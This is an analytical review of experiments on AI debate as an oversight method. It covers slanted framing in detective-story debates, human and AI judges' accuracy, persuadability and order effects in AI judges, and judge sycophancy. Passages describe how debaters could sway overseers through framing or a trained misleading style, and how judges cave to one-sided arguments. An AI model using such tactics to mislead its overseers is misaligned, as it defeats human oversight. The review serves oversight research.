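Before showing a slanted debate to people, the researchers gave it to six AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They kept the debate only if at least one model switched its verdict towards the slanted side and none switched away from it. Otherwise they generated the debate again.

In the debates kept for the study, the six models picked the culprit in 78 per cent of verdicts when the culprit's accuser used slant and in 28 per cent when the rival's accuser used it. The framing shift was 25 points, half the difference between those figures, but it is inflated because the same verdicts determined which debates were kept. The screening rule alone guaranteed a shift of at least 16.7 points, or one model in six.

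The human result doesn't have this circularity, since people took no part in the screening. It still measures the effect of slant that had already worked on at least one judge, and unscreened slant might have moved people less. But training would also discard arguments that don't win, so the screened debates may be a better guide to trained debaters than a random sample.

The small number of stories is a more serious limit. The confidence interval comes from resampling the judges, so it shows how the result might vary if other people read the same debates, but not how it might vary with other mysteries, let alone with questions about medicine or software. *The generalizability crisis* criticizes psychology researchers for often allowing for differences between participants but not between the materials they use. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with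 stimuli* (2019) adds that recruiting more participants doesn't solve the problem and can make false positives more common.

Each story appeared both with one side slanted and with the other side slanted, so a story's difficulty alone couldn't have produced the shift. But slant might work well in two of the stories and hardly at all in the other two, and four stories are too few to estimate how much its effect varies.

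### Speaking order or different stories

Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 per cent when that debater spoke second. In the unslanted debates the gap was wider, at 75 per cent against 32 per cent. Liu and colleagues call this a substantial effect of speaking order and say their balanced design avoids confounding.

The speaking order was balanced across stories but fixed within each one. The culprit's accuser always spoke first in the quarterback and necklace stories and always spoke second in the briefcase and trophy stories. The 22-point gap is therefore between two pairs of stories as well as two speaking orders. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 51 per cent for the trophy story and 29 per cent for the briefcase story, which is also a 22-point gap, even though the speaking order was the same in both.

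Votes on the puzzle website are a rough check on whether the briefcase and trophy stories were just harder. The third column of this table gives the number of readers who voted either of the two debated suspects guilty, and the share of those votes that went to the culprit.

| Story | Culprit's accuser spoke | Website votes for the culprit | Debate judges who were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterback | First | 84% | 72% |
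| Necklace | First | 53% | 66% |
| Briefcase | Second | 58% | 29% |
| Trophy | Second | 86% | 51% |

Website readers did about equally well on both pairs of stories, averaging 68 per cent on the quarterback and necklace stories and 72 per cent on the briefcase and trophy stories. Debate judges averaged 69 per cent on the first pair and 40 per cent on the second. The briefcase and trophy mysteries don't seem harder for people who read the whole story, which makes an effect of speaking order more plausible. But the debates contained only selected facts, and the selection might have put the culprit's accusers at a disadvantage in those two cases.

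Other research doesn't settle whether the effect came from the speaking order or the story. Carro and colleagues cite earlier evidence of a bias towards the second speaker. To avoid order effects, they had both debaters write at the same time and presented the arguments in both orders. Running each detective debate in both orders would have separated the effect of order from that of the story.

### Few judges could identify the slanted side

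After giving their verdicts, judges answered questions about bias, which the questionnaire defined as features of style, presentation or reasoning that might influence them. In slanted debates, 55 per cent said they had noticed bias, compared with 49 per cent in debates where the researchers had added none. Only 30 per cent correctly identified the slanted side, and 11 per cent also identified the kind of slant.

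The 88 judges who identified the slanted side chose it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the other judges. Spotting the slant may have helped them discount it. But the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, so judges who had already rejected a side may instead have been quicker to call it biased. If spotting the slant does cause the whole difference, about 85 per cent of judges would have to identify the slanted side before the slant stopped giving that side an advantage.

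Identifying the slanted side didn't make judges more accurate. Those who identified it were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for those who didn't. This isn't surprising, because the researchers slanted the correct side as often as the wrong one. A judge who knows that a debater is using slant has reason to give its presentation less weight, but still doesn't know whether its suspect is guilty.

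Confidence and experience were no better as safeguards. Judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. If anything, more confident judges were slightly more likely to choose the slanted side. Judges who said they were familiar with the kind of slant in their debate chose the slanted side as often as everyone else.

### Physical evidence helped in one story

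Two researchers classified the written explanations that 242 judges gave for their verdicts. Judges who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time (43 of 56), compared with 46 per cent for the rest (86 of 186). Liu and colleagues suggest testing whether judges would do better if someone drew their attention to such evidence.

Most of this difference comes from the necklace story, where 29 of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who didn't. In the quarterback story, judges who relied on physical evidence did worse, with 12 of 19 right compared with 31 of 41 who didn't rely on it. Only three judges relied on physical evidence in the other two stories combined.

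The decisive clue in the necklace story is physical, the heel marks, but many judges who went wrong focused on the rival's large pockets. Looking for physical evidence is good advice when the author has hidden the answer in it. It may not help with the payment page, where every log entry is a concrete record and the dispute is about which entries matter. It also did not reliably protect judges from slant. Among judges of slanted debates who relied on physical evidence, 31 of 45 sided with the slanted debater.

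### If both debaters can use slant

The experiment let only one side add slant, but in training either debater could learn to use it. A simple game shows what might follow. Assume that slant adds 8.6 points to the chance of winning for whoever uses it, costs nothing, and cancels out when both sides use it. Call the truth's own advantage *t*, meaning the number of points by which judges beat a coin flip when neither side uses slant. Then:

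accuracy = 50 + t + 8.6 (if the correct side uses slant) − 8.6 (if the wrong side uses slant)

In the unslanted detective debates, judges were right about 51.4 per cent of the time, so *t* was only 1.4. The table compares that case with an invented one in which the truth has a 15-point advantage.

| Who uses slant | Accuracy if t = 1.4 | Accuracy if t = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 51.4% | 65.0% |
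| Correct side only | 60.0% | 73.6% |
| Wrong side only | 42.8% | 56.4% |
| Both sides | 51.4% | 65.0% |

A debater wins more often by using slant, whatever its opponent does, so both will use it and accuracy will return to its original level. If only the wrong side uses slant, accuracy falls, dropping below chance whenever *t* is less than 8.6. In the experiment, judges were right in about 60 per cent of debates when the correct side used slant and 43 per cent when the wrong side did. The game's figures match these because they come from the same data, so the match doesn't test the game's assumptions.

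Discouraging slant could therefore backfire if only honest debaters comply. With *t* at 1.4, accuracy would drop from 51.4 to 42.8 per cent, which is worse than if both sides used slant. A judge would score above both figures if the truth started with a larger advantage. Detective stories may understate that advantage, because writers deliberately make innocent people look guilty.

The assumption that slants cancel most needs testing, because none of the 68 debates added slant to both sides. It has some support from Pennington and Hastie's study, in which jurors convicted at similar rates whether both sides or neither told their case as a story. But two slants can balance each other and still make the evidence harder to follow. If both debaters bury the facts in jargon and *t* falls from 15 to 5, accuracy drops from 65 to 55 per cent, even though neither side gains an advantage.

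A trained debater might also find a slant with an effect larger than 8.6 points, since the debaters in this experiment only followed instructions to use a particular style, with no practice and no knowledge of the individual judge. That stronger slant might work better for a simple false explanation than for a complicated true one.

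## Whether AI debate makes human judges more accurate

The detective experiment measured how far slant can move a verdict, but not whether people judge better with a debate than without one. Other researchers have tested this by letting both debaters argue freely about questions with known answers. Most found that debate makes people's judgments more accurate. Results are best when the judge can trust the quoted evidence. Even so, some judges start with the right answer and end with the wrong one.

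### Questions about a story the judge can't read

In the first experiments, published in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave human judges hard reading-comprehension questions with short arguments for two rival answers. The arguments did not make the judges significantly more accurate. Michael and colleagues suggest two reasons in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The judges had 90 seconds to skim the passage, so they may have paid little attention to the arguments. The debates also stopped after one rebuttal at most, so nobody had to defend a claim for long.

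Michael and colleagues used the same kind of question but hid the passage, a science fiction story of about 28,000 characters, from the judges. Judges saw only the short extracts each side quoted. They could ask questions, and could extend the debate for a small deduction from their score. The debaters were human, most of them from New York University's debate team. Judges picked the right answer in 84 per cent of 154 debates, compared with 74 per cent of 96 consultancies. When GPT-4 argued instead, debate had no advantage (78 per cent against 80). The model kept reusing quotations and argued badly for wrong answers.

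The researchers also read the roughly two dozen debates that judges had got wrong and noted every cause they could find for each mistake. They blamed rhetoric and style for 8 per cent of the mistakes and an appeal to a false intuition for 29 per cent. In 38 per cent the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 46 per cent the honest side had failed to use important evidence. These figures suggest that framing was a minor problem, but they may understate its effect, since some judges may have missed a clear argument because the other side told a better story.

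Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested AI debaters on the same kind of story in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two copies of a model argued for three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. A consultant had 300 words, so that judges read about the same amount in both formats. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate and 78 per cent after a consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60 per cent of the time.

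A program checked every quotation against the story and marked exact matches as verified. Judges were instructed to trust no other quotations. A debater could still choose a misleading extract, but couldn't invent one. Khan and colleagues think their results depend on this check. Without it, a debater defending the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer was right, and the judge would have no way of knowing.

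### Why more persuasive debaters helped

Khan and colleagues also tested whether debate makes judges more or less accurate as debaters become more persuasive. They had a model write up to 32 versions of each argument and a second model choose the one most likely to win the judge over. Neither step used the correct answers. In a tournament of 20 debaters, each debater was more persuasive when it argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. When copies of the same debater faced each other, the AI judge was more accurate if the debater was more persuasive. In consultancy, the judge was less accurate when the consultant was more persuasive, because choosing among several versions of an argument helped wrong consultants more than right ones.

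The tournament used ratings like those of chess players, with separate ratings for arguing the right and the wrong answer. If R is the rating of the debater with the right answer and W is its opponent's, then:

chance that the right answer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((W − R)/400))

A 200-point rating lead for the right answer gives it a 76 per cent chance of being chosen, which is about how often the strongest AI judge chose it when two copies of a strong debater met. If the debater arguing for the wrong answer were rated 200 points higher overall, the lead would vanish and the chance would fall to 50 per cent. The encouraging result therefore holds for evenly matched debaters, since a judge who favours the truth can still be swayed by the more skilful side.

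The stronger debaters were also persuasive partly because they had better evidence, not only because of style. The model a debater used had the biggest influence on its rating, and within each model family the stronger debaters quoted more verified text. The trend across debaters comes only from AI judges, since the human judges saw just one strong debater. Picking the best of 16 drafts is also a much weaker search for winning arguments than training on thousands of verdicts.

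Another test in the paper comes closer to separating content from framing. Khan and colleagues gave an AI judge debates with only quotations, only arguments, or both. Accuracy was highest with quotations alone and lowest with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations made the judge less accurate because they helped the side with the wrong answer more than the side with the right one. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments for human judges because they thought this was more natural to read, so they did not test whether people would also do better without them.

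### Disputed claims about COVID-19

Nobody has prior beliefs about an obscure science fiction story, which removes the bias that Irving and colleagues worried about most. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people do have prior beliefs. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. They assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer viruses than surgical ones. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources, and judges could question them over three rounds.

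Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent across 448 debates, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent across 448 consultancies. Debate raised accuracy about equally for mainstream judges (6.9 points) and sceptics (7.0 points), whereas consultancy lowered it by 7.5 points for mainstream judges and raised it by 5.0 for sceptics. Mainstream judges ended up 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics the gap was only 4.7 points, which could be due to chance. Each person judged several claims, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of sessions suggests.

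In 140 sessions, a judge who started with the right answer heard an unopposed consultant argue for the wrong one. About half of these judges switched to the wrong answer. Among mainstream judges, 60 per cent did.

Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a judge states and what turns out to be true, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering "fifty-fifty" would score 0.25, which is better than judges did after consultancy. Even after debate, judges who were more than 80 per cent sure were right less often than they thought.

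Two AI models classified the debaters' tactics. Conflicting evidence was by far the most common, followed by appeals to critical thinking and then alternative explanations. The debaters made little use of emotional appeals or storytelling, tactics that sway juries, which may be part of the reason people judged well. Rahman and colleagues also tried AI judges with the same backgrounds and beliefs as the human participants. These judges were right 78.5 per cent of the time when the debaters knew their beliefs and 77.3 per cent when they didn't, so there was no sign that tailoring the arguments helped the wrong side. Only AI judges assessed a further set of claims about climate change, so the study tested people on COVID-19 claims alone.

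### Ten unfamiliar scientific topics

Carro and colleagues studied beliefs that people hold less firmly. Their study had 507 participants and covered ten developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and mirror-image molecules. For each topic, they wrote ten pairs of statements, one true and one false. In one pair, one statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other was that it only paid for research into them and then gave up.

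Participants first said what they believed about the topic in general, for example whether anyone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between the two specific statements, read a debate or consultancy, and chose again. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each. Each participant judged only one debate or consultancy, so nobody could learn from one case to the next.

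Among the 92 people in the main debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Among the 80 who talked to a consultant, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance. Consultancy nevertheless raised people's average confidence sharply, from 57 to 73 out of 100, while debate raised it from 58 to 68.

The 16-point gain probably overstates what debate did. This group started well below chance, so it had more room to improve than the consultancy group. Two other groups also read a debate and gave a verdict before discussing it, and their accuracy rose by 11.0 and 3.8 points. Across all three groups, a total of 324 people, accuracy rose from 48 to 59 per cent, a gain of about 10 points.

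A fourth group read a debate about one statement and then judged a different statement on the same topic. They were right 58.4 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 49 to 67. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the interval is also compatible with guessing.

Even the pooled figure of 59 per cent is far below the 88 per cent in Khan and colleagues' study. One likely reason is that these debates had no checked quotations, and participants were instructed not to look anything up. In the debate about supersonic flights, one side pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The other replied that no reliable supersonic airliner existed, so there was nothing to ban. A participant who had never heard of Concorde had to decide which side to believe without being able to check. But the studies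 also differ in other ways, since Khan and colleagues' judges had passed a selection test and practised for weeks, while these participants had no practice.

### Starting from the wrong belief

The two studies' results seem to conflict for people who start with mistaken beliefs. Debate worked as well for COVID-19 sceptics as for everyone else. On the scientific topics, people with a mistaken general belief improved more than the others but were still much less accurate after the debate.

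| Study | Judge's general belief | Debate: before → after | Consultancy: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Carro and colleagues | Correct | 61.7% → 70.2% | 60.4% → 58.3% |
| Carro and colleagues | Mistaken | 20.0% → 44.4% | 37.5% → 34.4% |

The judges' initial accuracy explains much of this. COVID-19 sceptics were almost as accurate as mainstream judges before they read anything, so their general outlook had little to do with their answers on these claims. Carro and colleagues wrote each false statement to follow from the mistaken general belief, and only a fifth of the people who held that belief began with the right answer. Their study is therefore the harder test of whether debate can overcome a bias. Debate more than doubled accuracy in that group,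 but most of the group still chose the false statement.

Judges' confidence was some guide to whether they were right. Across the main debate group and one of the discussion groups, accuracy was 61 per cent overall and 74 per cent among judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more. Khan and colleagues' human judges were 94 per cent accurate at a similar cut-off, which kept about two-thirds of the questions. But in the detective experiment, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. An overseer who plans to discard uncertain verdicts would first need to know whether confident judges are more accurate in that setting.

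### Panels of people

To test whether several judges might catch mistakes that one misses, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 people who had already given individual verdicts into 72 groups of three and worked out how each group would have voted. The members of each group had read debates on the same statement. A simple majority vote would have been right 43.1 per cent of the time before the debate and 62.5 per cent after. Weighting each vote in proportion to the judge's confidence raised these figures to 45.8 and 65.3 per cent.

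Weighted voting gave the best human result in the study, but it was right for only two more groups out of 72 than a simple majority. Part of the gain from debate comes from majority voting itself, which exaggerates whichever way most people lean. Most of these judges were wrong before the debate and most were right after it, so voting widened the difference. Three independent judges who are each right 59 per cent of the time would reach a correct majority 63 per cent of the time, which is close to what these groups achieved.

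Voting helped less when most of a group shared a mistake. With weighted votes, groups in which most members held the correct general belief were right 86 per cent of the time after the debate, compared with 44 per cent for groups in which most were mistaken. This fits the theoretical argument that voting can't correct an error that most of a jury shares.

Discussing the debate did not clearly change people's accuracy. When two to four people discussed it in a chat room, their accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent. When one person discussed it with two AI models, one arguing for each statement, the person's accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, which could be due to chance.

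### AI judges on the same questions

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges, most of them weaker than the debaters. The results varied from model to model.

| AI judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
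| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, are too large to be due to chance. Most of these judges already knew the answers from their training, so a debate could add little and could make them less accurate. In Khan and colleagues' study, the AI judges couldn't have known the story, and the strongest went from 48 per cent accuracy without help to 76 per cent after a debate. Debate may help more by supplying missing facts than by correcting a belief the judge already has.

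The researchers imitated people with mistaken beliefs by instructing some AI judges to hold the false general belief unless the debate gave them good reason to change. Few changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved most, from 4 to 20 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13 to 8 per cent. The judges may have been following the first part of the instruction, so this is weak evidence of how an AI judge would treat a belief of its own.

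The study's most worrying result was that, on panels of AI judges, minorities with the false belief were less likely to change their answer than minorities with the correct one. The researchers built the panels from copies of Claude Sonnet 4, gave some copies the correct general belief and others the false one, and had them discuss the debate. In panels of three, a copy that was alone in holding the correct belief gave up the right answer 25.8 per cent of the time. A copy that was alone in holding the false belief switched to the right answer only 17.7 per cent of the time, even though it had reported less confidence. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5 and 8.6 per cent.

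In mixed panels, which combined different models with different invented backgrounds, the pattern reversed. On seven-judge panels, minorities with the right answer gave it up 11.1 per cent of the time, while minorities with the wrong answer switched to the right one 27.8 per cent of the time. The difference between mixed and uniform panels is clear with seven judges but could be due to chance with three. Its cause is also uncertain, because the researchers changed the models and the backgrounds together. Copies with the false belief may simply have stuck more closely to their instructions. No human panel showed the same stubbornness, so the result is a reason for caution about using many copies of one AI as a jury, but it isn't evidence about people.

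Forcing uniform panels to agree lowered their accuracy from 49 to 44 per cent during the discussion, mainly because panels that started with a correct majority switched to a wrong answer.

### When the AI is usually right

Most of these studies compare debate with a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always agrees with that consultant scores 50 per cent. But an AI system in ordinary use gives its best answer, and if it is right on three questions out of four, a judge who always agrees with it scores 75 per cent. A debate that produces 70 per cent accuracy is therefore better than always agreeing with the consultant, but worse than always agreeing with the ordinary AI system.

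Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, argue that oversight methods should have to outperform this kind of deference. They reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people who chatted with an AI model while answering difficult questions did better than either the model or unaided humans. On the factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people did well by giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the model's when they didn't. That works only while people know things the model doesn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

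The 2022 experiment didn't involve debate, so this doesn't directly undermine the debate studies. Judges who had never read a story couldn't have known what happened in it, and the two later studies measured each group's improvement from its own starting point. But prior knowledge may still have helped. Someone who remembers seeing Concorde will find it easier to choose between two accounts of supersonic flight, and overseers of a far more capable AI may have no such knowledge.

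Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They chose questions that few participants would know the answers to. In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions after chatting with GPT-3.5, which had got three of the four right when the researchers asked it directly. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate. This group was right 73 per cent of the time and the other group 69 per cent, so neither was more accurate than the model alone, at 75 per cent.

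Reading both arguments did help on the questions that the model had got wrong. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that analysis, but it suggests where debate might be useful. A person who defers to a reliable model will usually be right, and needs an opposing argument most when the model is mistaken. However, people who had read both arguments had worse Brier scores, and they trusted a mostly correct model less than its accuracy warranted.

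The second experiment gave people far better conditions. Each of 106 freelancers judged 48 answers from GPT-4, again 75 per cent of them correct, and could spend about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half the freelancers also received a list of things to look up, written by the same model. Both groups were right about 74 per cent of the time. Ten other people who did the research without seeing the model's answer were right 73 per cent of the time.

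The research tended to make people more confident in the model's answer, including when it was wrong, even in the group that earned a $15 bonus for each correct verdict. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. A long wrong answer usually contains plenty of true statements, and confirming each one may have made people surer of the conclusion.

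Slant exploits the same weakness, since every statement in a one-sided case can survive checking. A debate judge who knows which answer the AI gave first may treat that side's evidence in the same way. However, neither experiment tested a full debate. The conference version of *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) cautions that its results provide little evidence about the promise of other oversight methods.

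### How accuracy can rise while framing still sways judges

A gain in average accuracy is the number of judges debate corrected minus the number it misled. Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues published percentages detailed enough to calculate both numbers. The figures for Carro and colleagues' debates combine the three groups who judged the statement they had read about.

| Study and method | Wrong at first, then right | Right at first, then wrong |
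|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Debate corrected judges who started out wrong no more often than consultancy did. It did better because it misled fewer of those who were already right, presumably because an opponent defended the right answer. Debate should protect judges from a slanted case in this way, but roughly one in six who began with the right answer still abandoned it. If none had, accuracy on the COVID-19 claims would have been 80 per cent instead of 70.

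Not all of those losses are due to framing. Some judges were guessing both times and would have switched answers regardless of what they read, and others read a weak argument for the right answer. The studies can't separate these causes because each question had only one version of the debate's content, and nobody varied the presentation while keeping that content the same.

Framing could have a large effect on verdicts without changing judges' average accuracy. Suppose the better-presented side gains 8.6 points, as the slanted side did in the detective experiment, and the right answer is better presented in half of all debates. Judges who average 70 per cent would then be right 78.6 per cent of the time when the right answer is better presented and 61.4 per cent of the time when it is not. Their average would still be higher than the 63 per cent they managed alone, even though presentation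 would be changing about one verdict in twelve.

Khan and colleagues' quotation-only test suggests that free prose helps the wrong side more than the right one, at least with an AI judge. If the same is true of human judges, framing has reduced the gains in accuracy seen from debate so far, and a protocol that limited framing could increase them.

An average can also hide a rare argument that works nearly every time. Suppose judges are right in 70 per cent of ordinary debates, but one style of misleading argument fools them 90 per cent of the time and appears in one debate out of ten. Overall accuracy is then 64 per cent, which would look like a success in any of these experiments. If every debater with a wrong answer learned to argue in that style, accuracy would fall to 10 per cent. None of the AI debaters in these human studies was trained by reinforcement learning on the verdicts of its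 human judges, so none had the chance to find such an argument and keep using it.

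## Language models as judges of competing arguments

Training a debater takes more verdicts than people can supply, so AI models will probably give most of them. Carro and colleagues found that debate made people more accurate but had mixed effects on AI judges. An AI judge might favour the side with better evidence, the more skilful writer, or the argument that came last. Researchers have begun to distinguish these possibilities by changing the advocate, the order or the wording while keeping the case the same.

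### Fifteen appeals that divided the court

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how far an AI judge's verdict depends on who argues each side. They used 15 appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, in which at least one judge had dissented. The cases therefore have no verdict that all competent lawyers agree on.

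GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro acted as advocates. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case, with instructions to be as convincing as possible while staying faithful to the facts. The advocates always saw the facts and the central legal question, and for half of the arguments they also saw a summary of what the real lawyers had argued. This produced 1,200 arguments.

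The judges were 20 set-ups of AI models that varied in model size and amount of step-by-step reasoning. In each of 24,000 trials, a judge read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each party, written by two different advocates, then named the party that should win. Advocates were assigned to parties at random, so an advocate could not do well overall just by getting the stronger cases.

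### Measuring persuadability

*Persuadability* is how far a judge's verdict depends on who argues a side and not on which side it is. For two advocates who meet in n trials and win m₁ and m₂ of them, Suttle and Lillis define it as

pairwise persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

The measure is the distance between the better advocate's win rate and 0.5. It runs from 0, when the two advocates win equally often, to 0.5, when one always wins. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, the measure is 0.25.

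Persuadability is equivalent to the half-difference in the payment-page example. Suppose an AI judge blames the update in 80 per cent of trials when the better advocate argues for that side, and in 30 per cent when the weaker advocate does. Half the difference is 25 points. The better advocate therefore wins 80 per cent of trials on one side and 70 per cent on the other, an average of 75 per cent, which is also 25 points above an even 50 per cent. But a framing shift compares two presentations of the same facts, whereas these advocates could also make different legal points, so persuadability combines the effects of content and framing.

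The judges' persuadability, averaged over all pairs of advocates, ranged from about 0.08 to 0.20, so the more successful advocate in a pair typically won 58 to 70 per cent of the time. In each judge's most lopsided pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the more successful advocate won between 63 and 91 per cent of the time.

The lowest averages are partly noise. The formula does not account for which advocate came out ahead, so chance differences raise the score instead of cancelling out. With about 100 trials per judge for each pair of advocates, a judge choosing at random would score about 0.04 on average. Every judge's result was still statistically significant.

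A high score isn't necessarily a fault, since a better argument should move a judge. Suttle and Lillis don't propose a correct score. Using two copies of the same model as debaters doesn't remove the problem, because one copy will sometimes write a better argument by chance, and a persuadable judge will reward it.

### Independent judgement or guesswork

A low score could mean either that the judge forms its own view of the case and keeps it no matter who argues, or that it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one and chooses more or less at random. Both kinds of judge would give the two advocates about equal numbers of wins.

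Suttle and Lillis first counted the cases, out of 15, in which each judge clearly favoured one party, as a judge with its own view should. The large commercial models did so somewhat more often, but the pattern was weak. They then repeated the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the order of the parties and their arguments reversed. Depending on the judge, the verdict changed in 11 to 58 per cent of trials, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random verdicts. The highest figure was for GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning, which also had one of the lowest persuadability scores.

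Some of these verdicts would have changed even without reordering, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Suttle and Lillis measured how often each judge gave its usual answer when it read no arguments, and concluded that order had an effect beyond this ordinary variation. This is convincing for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a larger reasoning budget, which gave its usual answer 97 per cent of the time. Two runs should therefore disagree in at most 6 per cent of cases, but reversing the order changed 18 per cent of its verdicts. The conclusion is less convincing for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which changed 11 per cent of its verdicts. With a small reasoning budget, that model gave its usual answer 89 per cent of the time, so two runs would disagree in 11 to 20 per cent of cases anyway. Showing each judge the same arguments twice in the same order would have been a better comparison.

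Seven of the 20 judges significantly favoured a position, five of them the second and two the first. The other 13 also changed verdicts when the order changed, but some changes favoured the first position and others the second, so most of the instability wasn't a simple preference for one position.

The order in which answers are presented matters more when the choice is close. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had AI judges compare pairs of answers to 650 questions in both orders. When the answers came from the same model and were therefore similar in quality, even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of cases. Human judges were inconsistent on about a third of comparisons in the harder tasks. A debate between two copies of one model may well give a judge a similarly close choice.

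Another test gave each judge an argument for only one side. The judge first decided a case without arguments, then received an argument by GPT-5.1 for the opposite result. It should often keep its decision if it holds its own view of the case, but switch if it can't evaluate arguments, because it has only one to follow.

| Judge | Average persuadability | Verdict changed when order was reversed | Verdict changed after a one-sided argument |
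|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger reasoning budget | 0.103 | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 0.108 | 17% | 17% |
| Magistral Small | 0.109 | 38% | 86% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 0.089 | 58% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 0.185 | 24% | 74% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 0.195 | 26% | 93% |

The first four judges have similar persuadability scores, apparently for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 usually kept their original view, whereas Magistral and GPT-5-nano accepted almost any argument they heard alone and had trouble choosing between two. The last two judges also accepted arguments they heard alone but more consistently preferred one advocate to another.

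The test can't show whether the two steadier judges had good reasons for their opinions, because a judge with a firm false belief would do equally well on it. In debate, holding on to a false belief would be the belief bias that Irving and colleagues feared.

The four Claude set-ups changed their verdicts more often when the opposing argument followed their first answer in the same conversation. They did so in 55 to 88 per cent of cases, compared with 11 to 44 per cent when the argument came in a fresh conversation without that answer, the method used for the table. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who seems to object. If so, asking an AI judge for its opinion halfway through a debate, which Irving and colleagues suggested as a way to detect unstable questions, might make the judge easier to sway.

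### Legal content or rhetorical form

GPT-5.1 may have beaten GPT-4o by making better legal points or by making the same points more persuasively. Suttle and Lillis tried several ways to separate these two explanations.

If GPT-4o lost because it missed good points, giving it summaries of the real lawyers' arguments should narrow the gap. With the summaries, persuadability fell for 14 of the 20 judges, but the falls were small and none was statistically significant. This doesn't show that form explains the rest of the gap, because an advocate may select and combine the same legal points badly, which is partly a failure of content.

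Suttle and Lillis then had each of two advocates argue against a copy of itself, with only one copy seeing the summary. Each advocate argued before four judges, and the copy with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons, with win rates from 51 to 68 per cent. Only one comparison was statistically significant on its own. Suttle and Lillis calculate that eight out of eight would be unlikely by chance, but their calculation treats the comparisons as independent, and the judges seem to have read the same sets of arguments. The result suggests that content plays some role, particularly for GPT-4o, which gained more from the summary.

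Suttle and Lillis next compared countries. AI models have more knowledge of American law than Irish law, so if legal substance drives persuasion, a judge should be better at recognising a good argument in an American case. Average persuadability was higher for the American cases in 34 of 40 comparisons. But they had also noted a reason to expect the reverse, since a judge with good knowledge of the law needs less help from an advocate. There were also only five cases per jurisdiction, so the American ones may have been easier to argue well or badly.

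Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments for the same side and, in each pair, chose the one more likely to persuade a judge. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest overall, as the AI judges did. Neither put GPT-4o last, although the AI judges consistently found it the least persuasive. The AI judges may have been responding to something the graduates didn't value. But the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, and guessing would have produced about 90 agreements, so their choices are a weak standard for evaluating the AI judges.

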